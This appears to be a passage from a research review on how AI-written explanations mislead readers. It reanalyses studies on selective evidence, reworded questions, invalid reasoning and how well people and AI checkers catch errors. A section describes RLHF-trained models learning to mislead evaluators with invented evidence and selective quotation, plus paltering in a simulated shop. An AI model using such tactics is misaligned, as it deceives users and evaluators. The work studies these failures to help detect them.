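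| Model that wrote the explanation | Convincing, before | Convincing, after | Fluency | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 4.85 | 4.68 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | 4.55 | 3.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 | 4.46 | 4.04 |

All three rises are statistically significant, but only GPT-4's is large. The steps on the scale are two points apart, so its rise of 0.57 is equivalent to a little over a quarter of the ratings moving up one step. For Claude and GPT-3.5, the equivalent shares are 3% and 5%.

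The "before" ratings cast doubt on the comparison between models. Raters gave them before seeing any explanation, so the averages should have been about the same, but they differ by as much as 0.78, which is more than any of the explanations added. People who read GPT-4's explanations ended up less convinced than the others had been at the start. GPT-4 may have written the most persuasive explanations, or its readers' ratings may have had more room to rise. The raters also agreed poorly with one another.

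No group rated the answers twice without reading an explanation in between, so some of the rise could come from being asked again. Participants also didn't rate explanations of the official answers, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more willing to accept any answer.

It is also debatable how wrong the answers were. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of, and the options were Canada, trouble, city, control and water. GPT-3.5 defended "trouble" by writing that the government has too much trouble "in dealing with various issues, conflicts, and challenges". This quietly changes the question from what the government has too much of to what it finds difficult. But plenty of people would accept "trouble" without an explanation, even if they thought "control" was better. Average ratings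 of about 3 or more before the explanation suggest that people often found the second-best answer at least acceptable. Some of those who then raised their ratings may have noticed real merit in it.

Ajwani and colleagues also used three AI models as raters. The models' ratings add little, because they did not correlate significantly with people's ratings and, in the published table, are nearly identical whichever model wrote the explanations.

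### How often the strategies appeared

To find out how the explanations worked, the researchers had another model, GPT-4 Turbo, label them using a list of ten persuasion strategies. The table shows the range across the three models for the six most relevant strategies. The inference items are like the one about the pebbles, and the wrong answer is always "neutral".

| Strategy | Commonsense questions | Inference items |
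|---|---|---|
| Stressing the answer's advantages over the others | 79–90% | 20–37% |
| Selective evidence | 67–79% | 43–67% |
| Selective presentation of facts | 67–72% | 37–56% |
| Rewording the question | 48–57% | 92–95% |
| Exaggerated confidence | 38–65% | 62–78% |
| Logical fallacies | 10–28% | 6–17% |

The difference between the columns makes sense because a commonsense question often has several plausible answers, so a writer can defend the second-best one by choosing which facts to mention. An inference item gives all the relevant facts in one sentence, which leaves little to select, so the easiest way to defend a wrong label is to change what the label means.

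The low figures for fallacies do not mean that the rest of the reasoning was good, because replacing a question with a different one is also a logical fault but had its own label.

Some of these figures reflect the instructions, because the researchers asked the models to say why the other options were wrong and, for the commonsense questions, not to acknowledge that those options were possible. A model could hardly follow those instructions and still give a balanced comparison.

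The labels are also uncertain. To judge that evidence is selective, a labeller has to know what the writer left out, and language models are bad at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of clinical notes, one faulty and one clean. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was missing content.

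Even accurate labels would not show that these strategies are warning signs, because GPT-4 Turbo labelled only explanations of wrong answers. Ajwani and colleagues expect the same strategies in explanations of right answers. Someone explaining a correct answer also picks the relevant facts and says why the alternatives fail. If the strategies are equally common in both kinds of explanation, spotting them does not help a reader judge whether the answer is right.

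The researchers did not test which strategies affected the ratings. They suggest that the models relied more on wording than on reasoning, because most of them failed to find alternative routes through a branching diagram. Even GPT-4 failed almost half the time when the diagram had random labels and six branches of six steps. But only one route led to each answer in the diagram, while people can usually find many reasons for an answer to an everyday question. Failing the diagram task is therefore weak evidence about how a model finds those reasons.

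### Attempts to isolate the effect of misleading truths

Later studies come closer to measuring the separate effect of true but misleading statements. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss reasoning questions with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, that argued for an assigned answer. A newer model then tagged features of 3,563 conversations, with separate tags for false statements and for technically true statements that pointed to the wrong answer.

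When the AI adviser had to defend a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations and misleading ones in 68%. After the researchers allowed for the other features, misleading statements were associated with 1.58 times the odds of convincing someone who had disagreed. An increase of that size would take a 70% success rate to 79%. False statements had no significant link with success, but nearly every defence of a wrong answer contained some, which left few conversations without them for comparison.

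This is only a correlation. Misleading statements in the adviser's first message did not predict success, so some may have come later, when the person was already being persuaded. Human coders also agreed less about this tag than about any other. Only 51 conversations contained misleading statements without false ones, so the data can't show how well an adviser would do with true statements alone.

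*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told a model to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate information. People's belief in the theories still rose significantly, though much less than it fell when the model argued against them. The effect may have been weaker partly because the model promoted the theory as instructed only 85.2% of the time. The study distinguishes the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion, and suggests that the first may be a poor guide to the second. A few false claims may also have contributed to the rise in belief, since telling a model to be accurate doesn't guarantee that it is.

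Together, these results make it likely that true statements can mislead people to some extent. They also suggest that misleading people is harder with only true statements, so checking facts may still help readers.

### All the facts in a different order

A writer can change a reader's impression without leaving anything out. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, on 160 scenarios. In each scenario, the models summarised the same six facts twice, once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal such as increasing enrolment. Three of the facts favoured the goal and three counted against it.

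The models included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts in the neutral summaries and 98.5% in the summaries written with a goal. The goal mainly changed how the models presented the facts. They put favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones in about 11 more of every 100 possible pairs, and all 12 models chose more flattering words.

In one scenario, a family was considering a health insurance plan that could require it to pay up to $8,900 a year. The neutral summary gave the figure and warned that costs could be unpredictable. The summary meant to increase enrolment described the maximum as "just $8,900". The plan covered care outside its network only in emergencies, which this summary called an "emergency safety net". It also claimed that this restriction kept premiums low, which was not among the facts.

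Two annotators compared pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. Among the 25 pairs that scored highest for distortion, they picked the goal-driven summary as giving too favourable an impression in 56% of judgements, compared with 14% among the 25 lowest. The annotators had the full list of facts, though, while an ordinary reader would have only the summary. The study did not measure what such readers would believe or decide.

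### Models trained on human approval

In all these experiments, someone gave the model a side to defend. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that models also presented evidence selectively when nobody had told them to mislead. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve of.

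The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model in this way to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and to argue for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers, with the passage in front of them. They approved 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. With a more general form of training, based on votes from Chatbot Arena, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model's answers were hardly more accurate in either case.

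Approval of all answers, right and wrong combined, rose by only 6.0 and 9.4 points. This suggests that the evaluators were not much more likely than before to approve right answers, and so got worse at telling them from wrong ones.

Wen and colleagues examined the arguments and found that the trained models invented more convincing evidence and also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. An evaluator can catch an invented quotation by searching the passage for it, but has to read the surrounding text, or the rest of the passage, to see that a real quotation misleads. The researchers give examples but no counts, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from selective quotation.

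*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured paltering, the selective use of true facts to mislead, in small Llama models before and after similar training. The models acted as assistants in a simulated shop, where they had information about the products and the customer could see only prices. According to an AI judge, paltering rose by 57.8% after training, and satisfaction with the replies rose too. In a regression that separated paltering from vague wording, empty rhetoric and unsupported claims, it lowered the value of customers' decisions by 0.49 units before training and by 0.89 after, when it was the most harmful of the four.

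The regression doesn't establish that paltering caused the bad decisions. An assistant has more reason to palter about a product that lacks what the customer wants, and buying such a product is a bad decision however the assistant describes it. People also agreed poorly about which replies were misleading, so the AI judge's labels are hard to verify.

### Noticing that the question has changed

The best evidence on reworded questions comes from research on politicians. Todd Rogers and Michael Norton recorded a speaker answering a question about universal healthcare, then attached the same answer to different questions (Harvard Magazine, *The Art of the Dodge*, 2012). In four studies reported in *The Artful Dodger*, they found that listeners could miss the switch when the question they heard was similar to the one the speaker answered. Listeners also rated a fluent answer to a similar question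 above a halting answer to the question asked.

Rogers and Norton think people usually listen to judge the speaker, and don't keep checking whether the answer fits the question. Listeners noticed more dodges when the question stayed visible during the answer. Chatbot users should therefore have some protection, since their question normally stays on the screen, although a long reply can push it out of sight. A reworded question may also be harder to notice in an explanation, which can state an answer to the original question but give reasons that address a different one.

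Experts can end up with an answer to the wrong question without anyone trying to mislead them. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system proved one version of a vaguely worded problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though it wasn't clear that he had meant that version. Forum members worked out the intended version, and GPT-5.2 Pro then helped extend the argument to resolve it. Checking the logic by computer does not remove this risk. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a proof checker compares a proof with the statement someone has encoded, and can't confirm that this statement captures the original question.

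## Whether the reasons support the conclusion: the news-headline experiment

A reader who can't look up an explanation's facts can still check its logical validity, meaning whether the reasons would support the conclusion if they were true. The main evidence that readers respond to validity comes from *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, where Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) report that deceptive explanations of false headlines persuaded people less when the reasons did not support the verdict.

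### Rating, reading and rating again

The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of these, 589 judged news headlines and 610 judged trivia statements. Each person rated 20 statements on the five-point scale from false to true. After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong.

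Participants were randomly assigned to see explanations or not. In the headline group, 289 people saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and 300 saw a label with an explanation. The experiment can therefore separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the label.

GPT-3 wrote the explanations. The researchers showed it a headline and 12 sample explanations from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, then had it complete "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...". The opening that mislabeled the headline led to a deceptive explanation. After filtering, 28 headlines remained, 17 true and 11 false, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. Most explanations were one to three sentences long.

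"Honest" here means only that the explanation defended the right verdict. One honest explanation misidentified Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, as its deputy secretary general. The full list of items in Danry and colleagues' 2024 preprint marks the black-box statement as false and the matte-black reply as deceptive, so the labels in the preprint's figure were swapped.

To code validity, each researcher independently split the headlines and explanations into premises and conclusions, then judged whether the premises, if true, would make the verdict true. They settled disagreements by discussion, but don't report how often they disagreed. Here is one explanation of each kind:

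| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland" (true) | "Fauci Awarded Nobel Peace Prize" (false) |
| AI's verdict | False | True |
| AI's reason | Biden had never visited troops in Poland, only troops in Germany who might go there. | Fauci received an honour for research on HIV and for encouraging international collaboration. |
| If the reason is true | The headline must be false. | The headline may still be false. |

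The first explanation fails because its reason is false. The second omits the fact that the honour was the Nobel Peace Prize.

### What explanations added to wrong labels

The paper reports that deceptive explanations changed belief by 0.32 points on false headlines and −0.72 on true ones, beyond the effect of a wrong label alone. These numbers are easy to misread because they are interaction terms, which compare differences between groups rather than the groups themselves. Adding up the regression's coefficients gives the average final rating after each kind of feedback:

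| AI's feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right label alone | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label alone | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Adding an explanation to a wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.25 points, while adding one to a right label lowered it by 0.07, a difference of 0.32. For true headlines, adding an explanation to a wrong label lowered belief by 0.25 points, while adding one to a right label raised it by 0.15, a difference of −0.40. The −0.72 is the difference between −0.40 and 0.32, not the drop in belief in true headlines caused by a deceptive explanation. That drop was 0.25 points beyond the effect of a wrong label alone.

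The label had a larger effect than the explanation. People rated false headlines 0.71 points higher after a wrong label alone than after a right label alone, and explanations widened this gap to 1.03 points. However, deceptive explanations led people to believe false headlines more than true ones, while after wrong labels alone they still believed true headlines slightly more.

Explanations also helped when the AI was right, widening the gap between ratings of true and false headlines by 0.22 points, but they shifted the gap by 0.50 points in the wrong direction when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same regardless of the AI's accuracy, explanations would help people tell true headlines from false ones overall once the AI was right about 70% of the time. In the experiment it was right about half the time, so explanations did harm on balance.

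Adding an explanation to a wrong label barely changed how people rated false trivia statements. The average rating was 3.48 with the label alone and 3.47 with an explanation. The researchers suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and so accept a label without a reason. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines (2.25 against 2.71 out of 5), so they may have known too little to question the label.

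Models newer than GPT-3 can also persuade people of wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with people taking a quiz for a reward. It lowered their accuracy when it argued for wrong answers, and it was more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to persuade.

### The comparison with honest explanations

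The title of the 2025 paper states that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones, but the evidence is the average size of the change, not how often people changed their minds. Ratings of false headlines moved by 0.39 points after honest explanations and 0.68 after deceptive ones. Ratings of true headlines moved by 0.54 and 0.94 points, respectively. The paper's table labels these results as headlines and trivia, but its two columns add up to exactly the 6,000 explained headline ratings, so they must be false and true headlines, as the paper's text describes them.

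The researchers suggest that deceptive explanations may share the novelty and emotional content that help false news spread. A simpler reason for their larger effect is that people had more room to move towards the wrong answer. Ratings of false headlines ended at 1.61 after honest explanations, having moved by an average of 0.39, so they can't have started above 2.00. They ended at 2.64 after deceptive explanations, having moved by an average of 0.68, so they can't have started below 1.96. If both groups of ratings started at the same level, it was about 2.0, which left 1 point of room below and 3 points above. Honest explanations would then have moved people about 39% of the way to the bottom of the scale, and deceptive ones about 23% of the way to the top.

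For true headlines, the same reasoning gives a starting average of about 3.25. Honest explanations then covered 31% of the available distance and deceptive ones 42%, so a difference in available distance doesn't explain that result.

An earlier pilot found a different pattern. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing*, had 128 people judge 14 headlines with GPT-3's explanations. The table shows their average accuracy scores, which take account of how sure each rating was:

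| | Before | After honest explanation | After deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |

Deceptive explanations had the larger effect on false headlines, but honest ones had the larger effect on true headlines, the reverse of the later result. Which kind is more persuasive probably depends on the headlines and on people's prior beliefs. Attributing the explanations to an AI rather than a human fact-checker made no significant difference in the pilot.

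*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites the 2025 paper for the claim that adversarial explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones. The claim is true of this set of headlines, but the evidence is too mixed to support a general rule.

### The effect of invalid reasoning

For validity, the researchers fitted another regression, which predicts a person's final rating of a headline:

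belief = 1.66 + 2.04T + 0.92D + 0.12I − 2.14TD − 0.10TI − 0.35DI + 0.31TDI

T is 1 for a true headline and 0 for a false one. D is 1 if the AI's verdict was wrong, and I is 1 if the explanation was invalid. For an invalid deceptive explanation of a false headline, T is 0 and the other two are 1, so the prediction is 1.66 + 0.92 + 0.12 − 0.35, or 2.35. The formula gives these averages:

| Explanation | False headlines | True headlines |
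|---|---|---|
| Honest, valid | 1.66 | 3.70 |
| Honest, invalid | 1.78 | 3.72 |
| Deceptive, valid | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| Deceptive, invalid | 2.35 | 2.46 |

The main result is another interaction term, −0.35 (p = 0.02). When explanations of false headlines were invalid, ratings were 0.23 points lower for deceptive explanations and 0.12 points higher for honest ones. The −0.35 is the difference between these two effects.

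Invalid reasoning thus weakened the deception without removing it. With valid explanations, people rated false headlines 0.92 points higher when the AI was wrong than when it was right. With invalid explanations, the difference was 0.57 points, about 60% as large.

The paper's discussion goes further, stating that invalid deceptive explanations of false headlines had no detectable effect on people, and that an explanation has to be logical to convince people of something false. This conflicts with the 0.57 if it is a claim about the whole effect of the AI's feedback. It makes more sense as a claim about what the reason added to the label, since people rated false headlines 2.35 after an invalid deceptive explanation and 2.39 after a bare wrong label. If that comparison is fair, an invalid reason was no more convincing than no reason, unlike in the copying-machine experiment, where empty reasons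 worked for small favours.

For true headlines, validity made almost no difference, with averages of 2.48 and 2.46. The researchers conclude that people need logic to accept a false headline but not to reject a true one. Their regression doesn't establish this contrast. The last coefficient in the formula, 0.31, measures how much the effect of validity differed between true and false headlines, and it is only about 1.5 times its standard error. In the text, the researchers report it as −0.31 and interpret it as the effect on true headlines alone.

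The trivia results are also inconclusive. The coefficient is −0.13 for trivia, with a standard error of 0.19, compared with −0.35 for headlines. The data are compatible both with no effect of validity on trivia and with an effect as large as the one for headlines.

### Ratings from people who saw no explanation

The paper states that the validity analysis used only ratings from people who saw explanations. These 300 people gave 6,000 ratings, but the regression table lists 11,780, the total number of headline ratings in the experiment.

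This is probably not a misprint. Another regression in the paper does use 6,000 ratings, and in it false headlines with deceptive explanations average 2.64. If those ratings were split into valid and invalid groups, at least one group would average 2.64 or more. The validity regression gives averages of 2.58 and 2.35, both lower, so it seems to include people who saw only labels.

The meaning of the −0.35 depends on how the researchers coded people who saw only a label. They may have given each label the validity of the explanation that other people saw with it. If so, nearly half the ratings behind that figure came from people who had no reasoning to judge, and the real effect of invalid reasoning could be larger than reported.

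Alternatively, the researchers may have counted every bare label as valid, which could happen if the data had a zero wherever there was no explanation. The "valid" average of 2.58 would then come mostly from people who read no explanation. The preprint lists four valid and seven invalid deceptive explanations of false headlines. If people saw each of them equally often, the valid ones must have averaged about 3.1 for the overall average to reach 2.64. Invalid reasoning would then have lowered belief by about 0.8 points, and the researchers' stronger wording would be close to right.

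The published averages fit this second possibility better, but match neither exactly. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues have made the data and code public in *mitmedialab/deceptive-AI*, so other researchers could determine which is right.

### Four headlines against seven

A more basic problem is that the validity of the explanations was not randomly assigned. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so comparing valid explanations with invalid ones also means comparing different headlines. The seven false headlines with invalid explanations include some absurd ones, such as a report that former vice-president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay. The four with valid explanations include the more believable claim that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it.

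Using honest explanations of the same headlines as a baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the researchers coded the validity of the honest and deceptive explanations separately. For the Musk headline, and for one claiming that Michelle Obama thought she and her husband deserved seats on the Supreme Court, the deceptive explanation was valid and the honest one invalid.

Suppose people found these two headlines 0.4 points more believable than the other nine, whatever the AI wrote. The two headlines account for two of the four valid deceptive explanations and two of the five invalid honest ones, so they would raise those groups' averages by 0.20 and 0.16. In a regression that coded each rating by its explanation, the coefficient for invalid honest explanations would then be 0.16 and the interaction would be −0.36, even if validity had no effect. The paper's figures are 0.12 and −0.35.

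If the researchers instead counted bare labels as valid, differences between headlines would have to account for a larger effect. The four headlines with valid explanations would have to be about 0.8 points more believable than the other seven. That is a large difference, but it is possible because one of the seven is an implausible headline about a secret hanging.

Everyone rated each headline before seeing the AI's verdict, so the experiment collected the data needed to check this. If the four headlines already had higher initial ratings, the difference can't be due to the explanations. But the validity regression predicts the final rating without including the first one.

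The researchers adjusted their standard errors because ratings of the same headline tend to be similar. This adjustment tends to understate the uncertainty when there are few headlines, and one side of the comparison has only four. The researchers also tested several other possible influences on belief, so a p-value of 0.02 is weaker evidence than it would be if they had run only one test.

### What counted as valid

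The researchers define an explanation as valid only if its truth guarantees the verdict, but some explanations they coded as valid don't meet this standard. The explanation defending the Musk headline includes his offer to buy Facebook but no plan to delete it. Another defends the false claim that Putin bombed a villa Biden owned in Ukraine. It describes the bombing of a road that passes the village where the villa supposedly stands, which doesn't show that the bombs hit the villa or that Putin sent them.

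The invalid explanations also vary in how closely they relate to their headlines. The text about Fauci at least concerns an honour, but the one defending a headline about the Obamas' divorce is a quotation about an election that doesn't mention divorce. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary for a general audience, describes invalid explanations as "unrelated to the news title". Being unrelated is a different fault from being invalid, since an explanation can be closely related to a headline and still fail to prove it.

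The result may therefore reflect relevance as much as logic. Readers may believe a text more when it repeats the headline's claim, without checking whether its reasons support that claim. González and colleagues similarly found that people accepted wrong answers because the evidence contained nearly the same words as the question.

For true headlines, about half of the valid deceptive explanations do little more than deny the headline. For example, the reason given for rejecting a report that the Florida House passed a bill creating an election police force is that the House did not pass such a bill. Such a denial is valid because every statement follows from itself, but it gives no independent reason to doubt the headline. This could be why valid explanations were no better than invalid ones at making people doubt true headlines.

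A change in belief also doesn't show what readers noticed. Someone may rate a headline lower because they spotted a gap in the argument, or because the text seemed odd or off topic. Experiments that ask people to report errors test this more directly.

### Length, reading ease and number of claims

The 2024 preprint also used 3,023 headline ratings to examine which features of deceptive explanations were associated with larger changes in belief. The researchers chose these analyses after seeing the data, and the texts differed in many ways at once, so the results are only hypotheses for later experiments to test.

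Explanations of false headlines seemed less convincing when they contained more claims. GPT-4 split each explanation into separate claims, and each additional claim was associated with a change in belief 0.13 points less favourable to the headline. For true headlines, the difference was only 0.03 points in the same direction. These results don't support the idea that filling a short explanation with claims makes it more persuasive, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that political conversations with more claims were more persuasive.

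GPT-4 also scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how likely the public would be to think it supported the verdict. For false headlines, when the average score was 0.2 higher, the change in belief was about 0.25 points more favourable to the headline. This relationship was statistically much stronger than the one with the researchers' own validity codes. But an absurd headline may lower both GPT-4's score for the reasoning and people's belief, and the scores are a model's guess at what people would think. For true headlines, the preprint reports a strong relationship, but the coefficients nearly cancel out, leaving almost none.

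GPT-4 also rated how likely people would be to think the individual claims were true, and these ratings had no significant relationship with changes in belief. But the analysis had little data, since it examined three features at once with only 11 false headlines.

The results for length are unusable as published. According to the preprint's text, longer deceptive explanations made people believe true headlines more, so long explanations might backfire. In the table, the effect has the opposite sign, which would mean that longer explanations deceived people more. Neither length nor reading ease had a significant effect for false headlines.

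For true headlines, deceptive explanations that scored as easier to read on the Flesch formula were associated with slightly lower belief in the headline, by about 0.01 points for each point on the formula's scale. This is what one would expect if easy text is more convincing, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.05).

### Knowledge, trust and reflection

The researchers also asked whether some people resisted deceptive explanations better than others, and they write that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline might be more easily deceived. But when the coefficients are added up, people rated false headlines lower for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge, by 0.18 points after an honest explanation, 0.16 after a bare wrong label and 0.05 after a deceptive explanation. Self-rated knowledge seems to have lost most of its benefit when the AI gave a false reason,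 but it didn't make people believe false headlines more.

People gave these knowledge ratings after seeing the AI's feedback. Reading a plausible explanation may make people feel they know more about the subject, so the explanation could have changed these ratings as well as their beliefs.

People who reported more trust in the AI followed its wrong labels more, but the added effect of an explanation varied little with trust. The researchers measured trust at the end of the experiment, and people who found the AI convincing may have come to trust it more by then.

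Participants also took a three-question test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question one's first answer. Those with higher scores were not significantly less swayed by deceptive explanations. This fits poorly with the researchers' suggestion that some people noticed the gaps in invalid reasoning, since reflective people should be better at that. The researchers didn't report whether reflective people responded more to validity, which would have been a better test of their suggestion.

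They nonetheless recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. Such lessons might help with the text about Fauci's honour, where the reader can ask which honour it was. The lessons would not help with the text about Biden and the troops in Poland, because its reasoning is valid but starts from false claims.

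## Which reasoning errors readers catch and which they miss

An explanation can be invalid because it contradicts itself or leaves out a step, and readers may notice one fault more easily than the other. The news-headline experiment grouped all its invalid explanations together, and its participants were never asked whether they had found a fault. Park and colleagues did ask, and they inserted one kind of error at a time into step-by-step reasoning about everyday moral situations.

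### Missing steps, contradictions and invented details

To make the flawed texts, the researchers started with error-free reasoning and picked a sentence that mattered to the verdict. For an omission, they deleted the sentence and smoothed over the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote the sentence to deny its main claim, so it clashed with the rest of the text. For an invented detail, they added something plausible that appeared in neither the image nor the description. Two annotators checked 120 of the flawed texts and confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of them.

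The table shows how often participants reported an error in each kind of text. The d' values are calculated using the 15.5% who reported an error in text that had none.

| | Reported an error | d' | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

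In the standard signal-detection model, a d' of 1.5 means that a reader shown a flawed text next to an error-free one would pick out the flawed one about 86% of the time. A d' of 0.75 means about 70%, and guessing gives 50%. Readers therefore detected missing steps better than chance, but much less well than the other errors. With about 200 readers for each kind of text, the difference in d' between contradictions and missing steps is about six times its standard error. The d' values for contradictions and invented details did not clearly differ.

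The result for invented details probably doesn't apply to most factual explanations. Park and colleagues' participants had the image and the description in front of them, so they could see when a detail was in neither. Someone who reads about the invented Leeds study of knuckle-cracking has nothing to compare it with.

People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who read error-free reasoning (average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23), while those who reported the error gave an average of 1.99. But the error-free average includes some people who wrongly reported an error. If they also averaged 1.99, the rest of that group averaged about 3.46, so people who missed an error may have trusted the system slightly less than people who correctly reported none. It is also unclear whether finding an error lowered trust, because people who already distrusted the system may have looked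 harder for errors.

Park and colleagues also counted the people who missed an error and still gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust. They made up 27.5% of those who read a text with a missing step, 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. The gap is mostly due to more people overlooking missing steps. Among only those who overlooked the error, about 45% gave a high rating to texts with a missing step, 47% to those with a contradiction and 39% to those with an invented detail, so people who overlooked a contradiction were about as likely to give a high rating as those who overlooked a missing step. An appendix to the paper gives higher figures for missing steps, 42% with correct verdicts and 35% with incorrect ones, which don't match the 27.5%.

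### Premises that readers supply themselves

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences on the page. Finding a missing step is harder, because the reader has to work out what the argument needs and then notice that it isn't there. Here is a false argument with and without its middle line:

| Premise stated | Premise missing |
|---|---|
| The Great Wall of China is more than 20,000 km long. | The Great Wall of China is more than 20,000 km long. |
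| Anything that long is visible from the Moon. | |
| So the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. | So the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. |

The version on the left is valid, but its second line is false. A fishing line 20,000 km long would be far too thin to see from the Moon, and the wall is only a few metres wide. The version on the right leaves out the false line, so its conclusion doesn't follow from its one true statement. A reader who fills that gap without thinking accepts the false line without having seen it.

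Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme, and people use them all the time. "Ann is a vegetarian, so she won't want the steak" leaves out the premise that vegetarians don't eat meat, which would be tedious to add. Listeners are used to supplying such premises, and this rarely causes trouble when the premises are true and everyone knows them.

Park and colleagues suggest that this habit partly explains why so few people reported missing steps. The habit also makes the 39.4% hard to interpret, because some people may have noticed the gap but thought the missing step too obvious to count as an error. Even among the annotators who checked the error-free texts, most disagreements were about borderline omissions. A better test would compare true missing premises with false ones, since only the false ones mislead a reader who supplies them.

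### AI checkers and missing steps

AI models also have trouble noticing missing steps. Park and colleagues gave the flawed texts to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced. Depending on the model, they caught 30–68% of missing steps, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details. In a smaller test with five attempts at each text, the checker caught every contradiction every time but never caught 58% of the missing steps. AI judges also did poorly on missing content in the experiment with clinical notes.

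The results for missing steps depended heavily on the instructions:

| Instructions to the checker | False alarms | Missing steps caught | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report any factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 0.35 |
| The same task, with definitions of the three error types | 20% | 79% | 1.65 |
| Definitions, plus an instruction to look for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 1.28 |

Defining the errors made the checker much better at finding missing steps without increasing false alarms. Telling it to look specifically for missing premises mostly made it more likely to report errors. It caught more missing premises, but it also reported errors in half of the error-free texts and caught fewer contradictions (82%, down from 98%) and invented details (80%, down from 99%).

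Suppose that 100 of 1,000 explanations lack a necessary step and the other 900 are sound. With the definitions alone, the checker would correctly report 79 and wrongly report 180, so 31% of its reports would be right. With the extra instruction, it would correctly report 90 and wrongly report 450, so 17% would be right. Someone following up every report would have to check about twice as many explanations to find 11 more errors.

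The human participants answered a question like the one in the first row. They might also have found more missing steps if told what to look for, but the experiment didn't test this.

Missing steps matter more if models often leave them out. Park and colleagues had the six models write their own reasoning about 200 situations and used GPT-5.2 to label the errors. They report that omissions were the most common error for every model, at roughly 56–68% of the reasoning texts. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a further test, in which only 23% of GPT-5.2's texts contained any error. The higher figures may be shares of the errors rather than of the texts. The 23% is also questionable, because they report using 50 texts for each set of instructions, and 23% of 50 is 11.5, which isn't a whole number of texts.

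The 23% rate is also barely above the checker's 20% false alarm rate on error-free texts. Many of the errors the checker found in the models' own reasoning could therefore be false alarms, and these may well be omissions, since judges disagree most about omissions. However, two people who reviewed a sample of the labels agreed with 92% of them. Omissions are probably the most common of the three errors, but the study doesn't establish how often models make them.

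### Contradictions in factual answers

Model explanations also contain contradictions that nobody planted. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues with the fictional system Theta, three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers had one. The first was the explanation about Brazil's share of South America's population. In the second, the model wrote that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. In the third, it wrote that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned the echidna as another.

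People agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself. Nineteen participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because of contradictions. But most people still accepted the answer, even though they only had to compare two numbers or two sentences in a short paragraph to notice the contradiction.

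Kim and colleagues write that people also relied less on contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. But agreement with the unexplained answers was only 3.5 points higher, at 73.2%, and that difference is smaller than its standard error. Contradictions seem to have removed the explanation's persuasive effect without making the answer clearly less believable than with no explanation. The comparison is also limited because the contradictions came from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in difficulty.

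Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, removed that problem by writing consistent and contradictory explanations for both right and wrong answers to the same questions. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. The contradictory explanation of the right answer said that they can, then claimed that diving was completely banned there. The contradictory explanation of the wrong answer said that they can't, then described the site as a popular diving destination.

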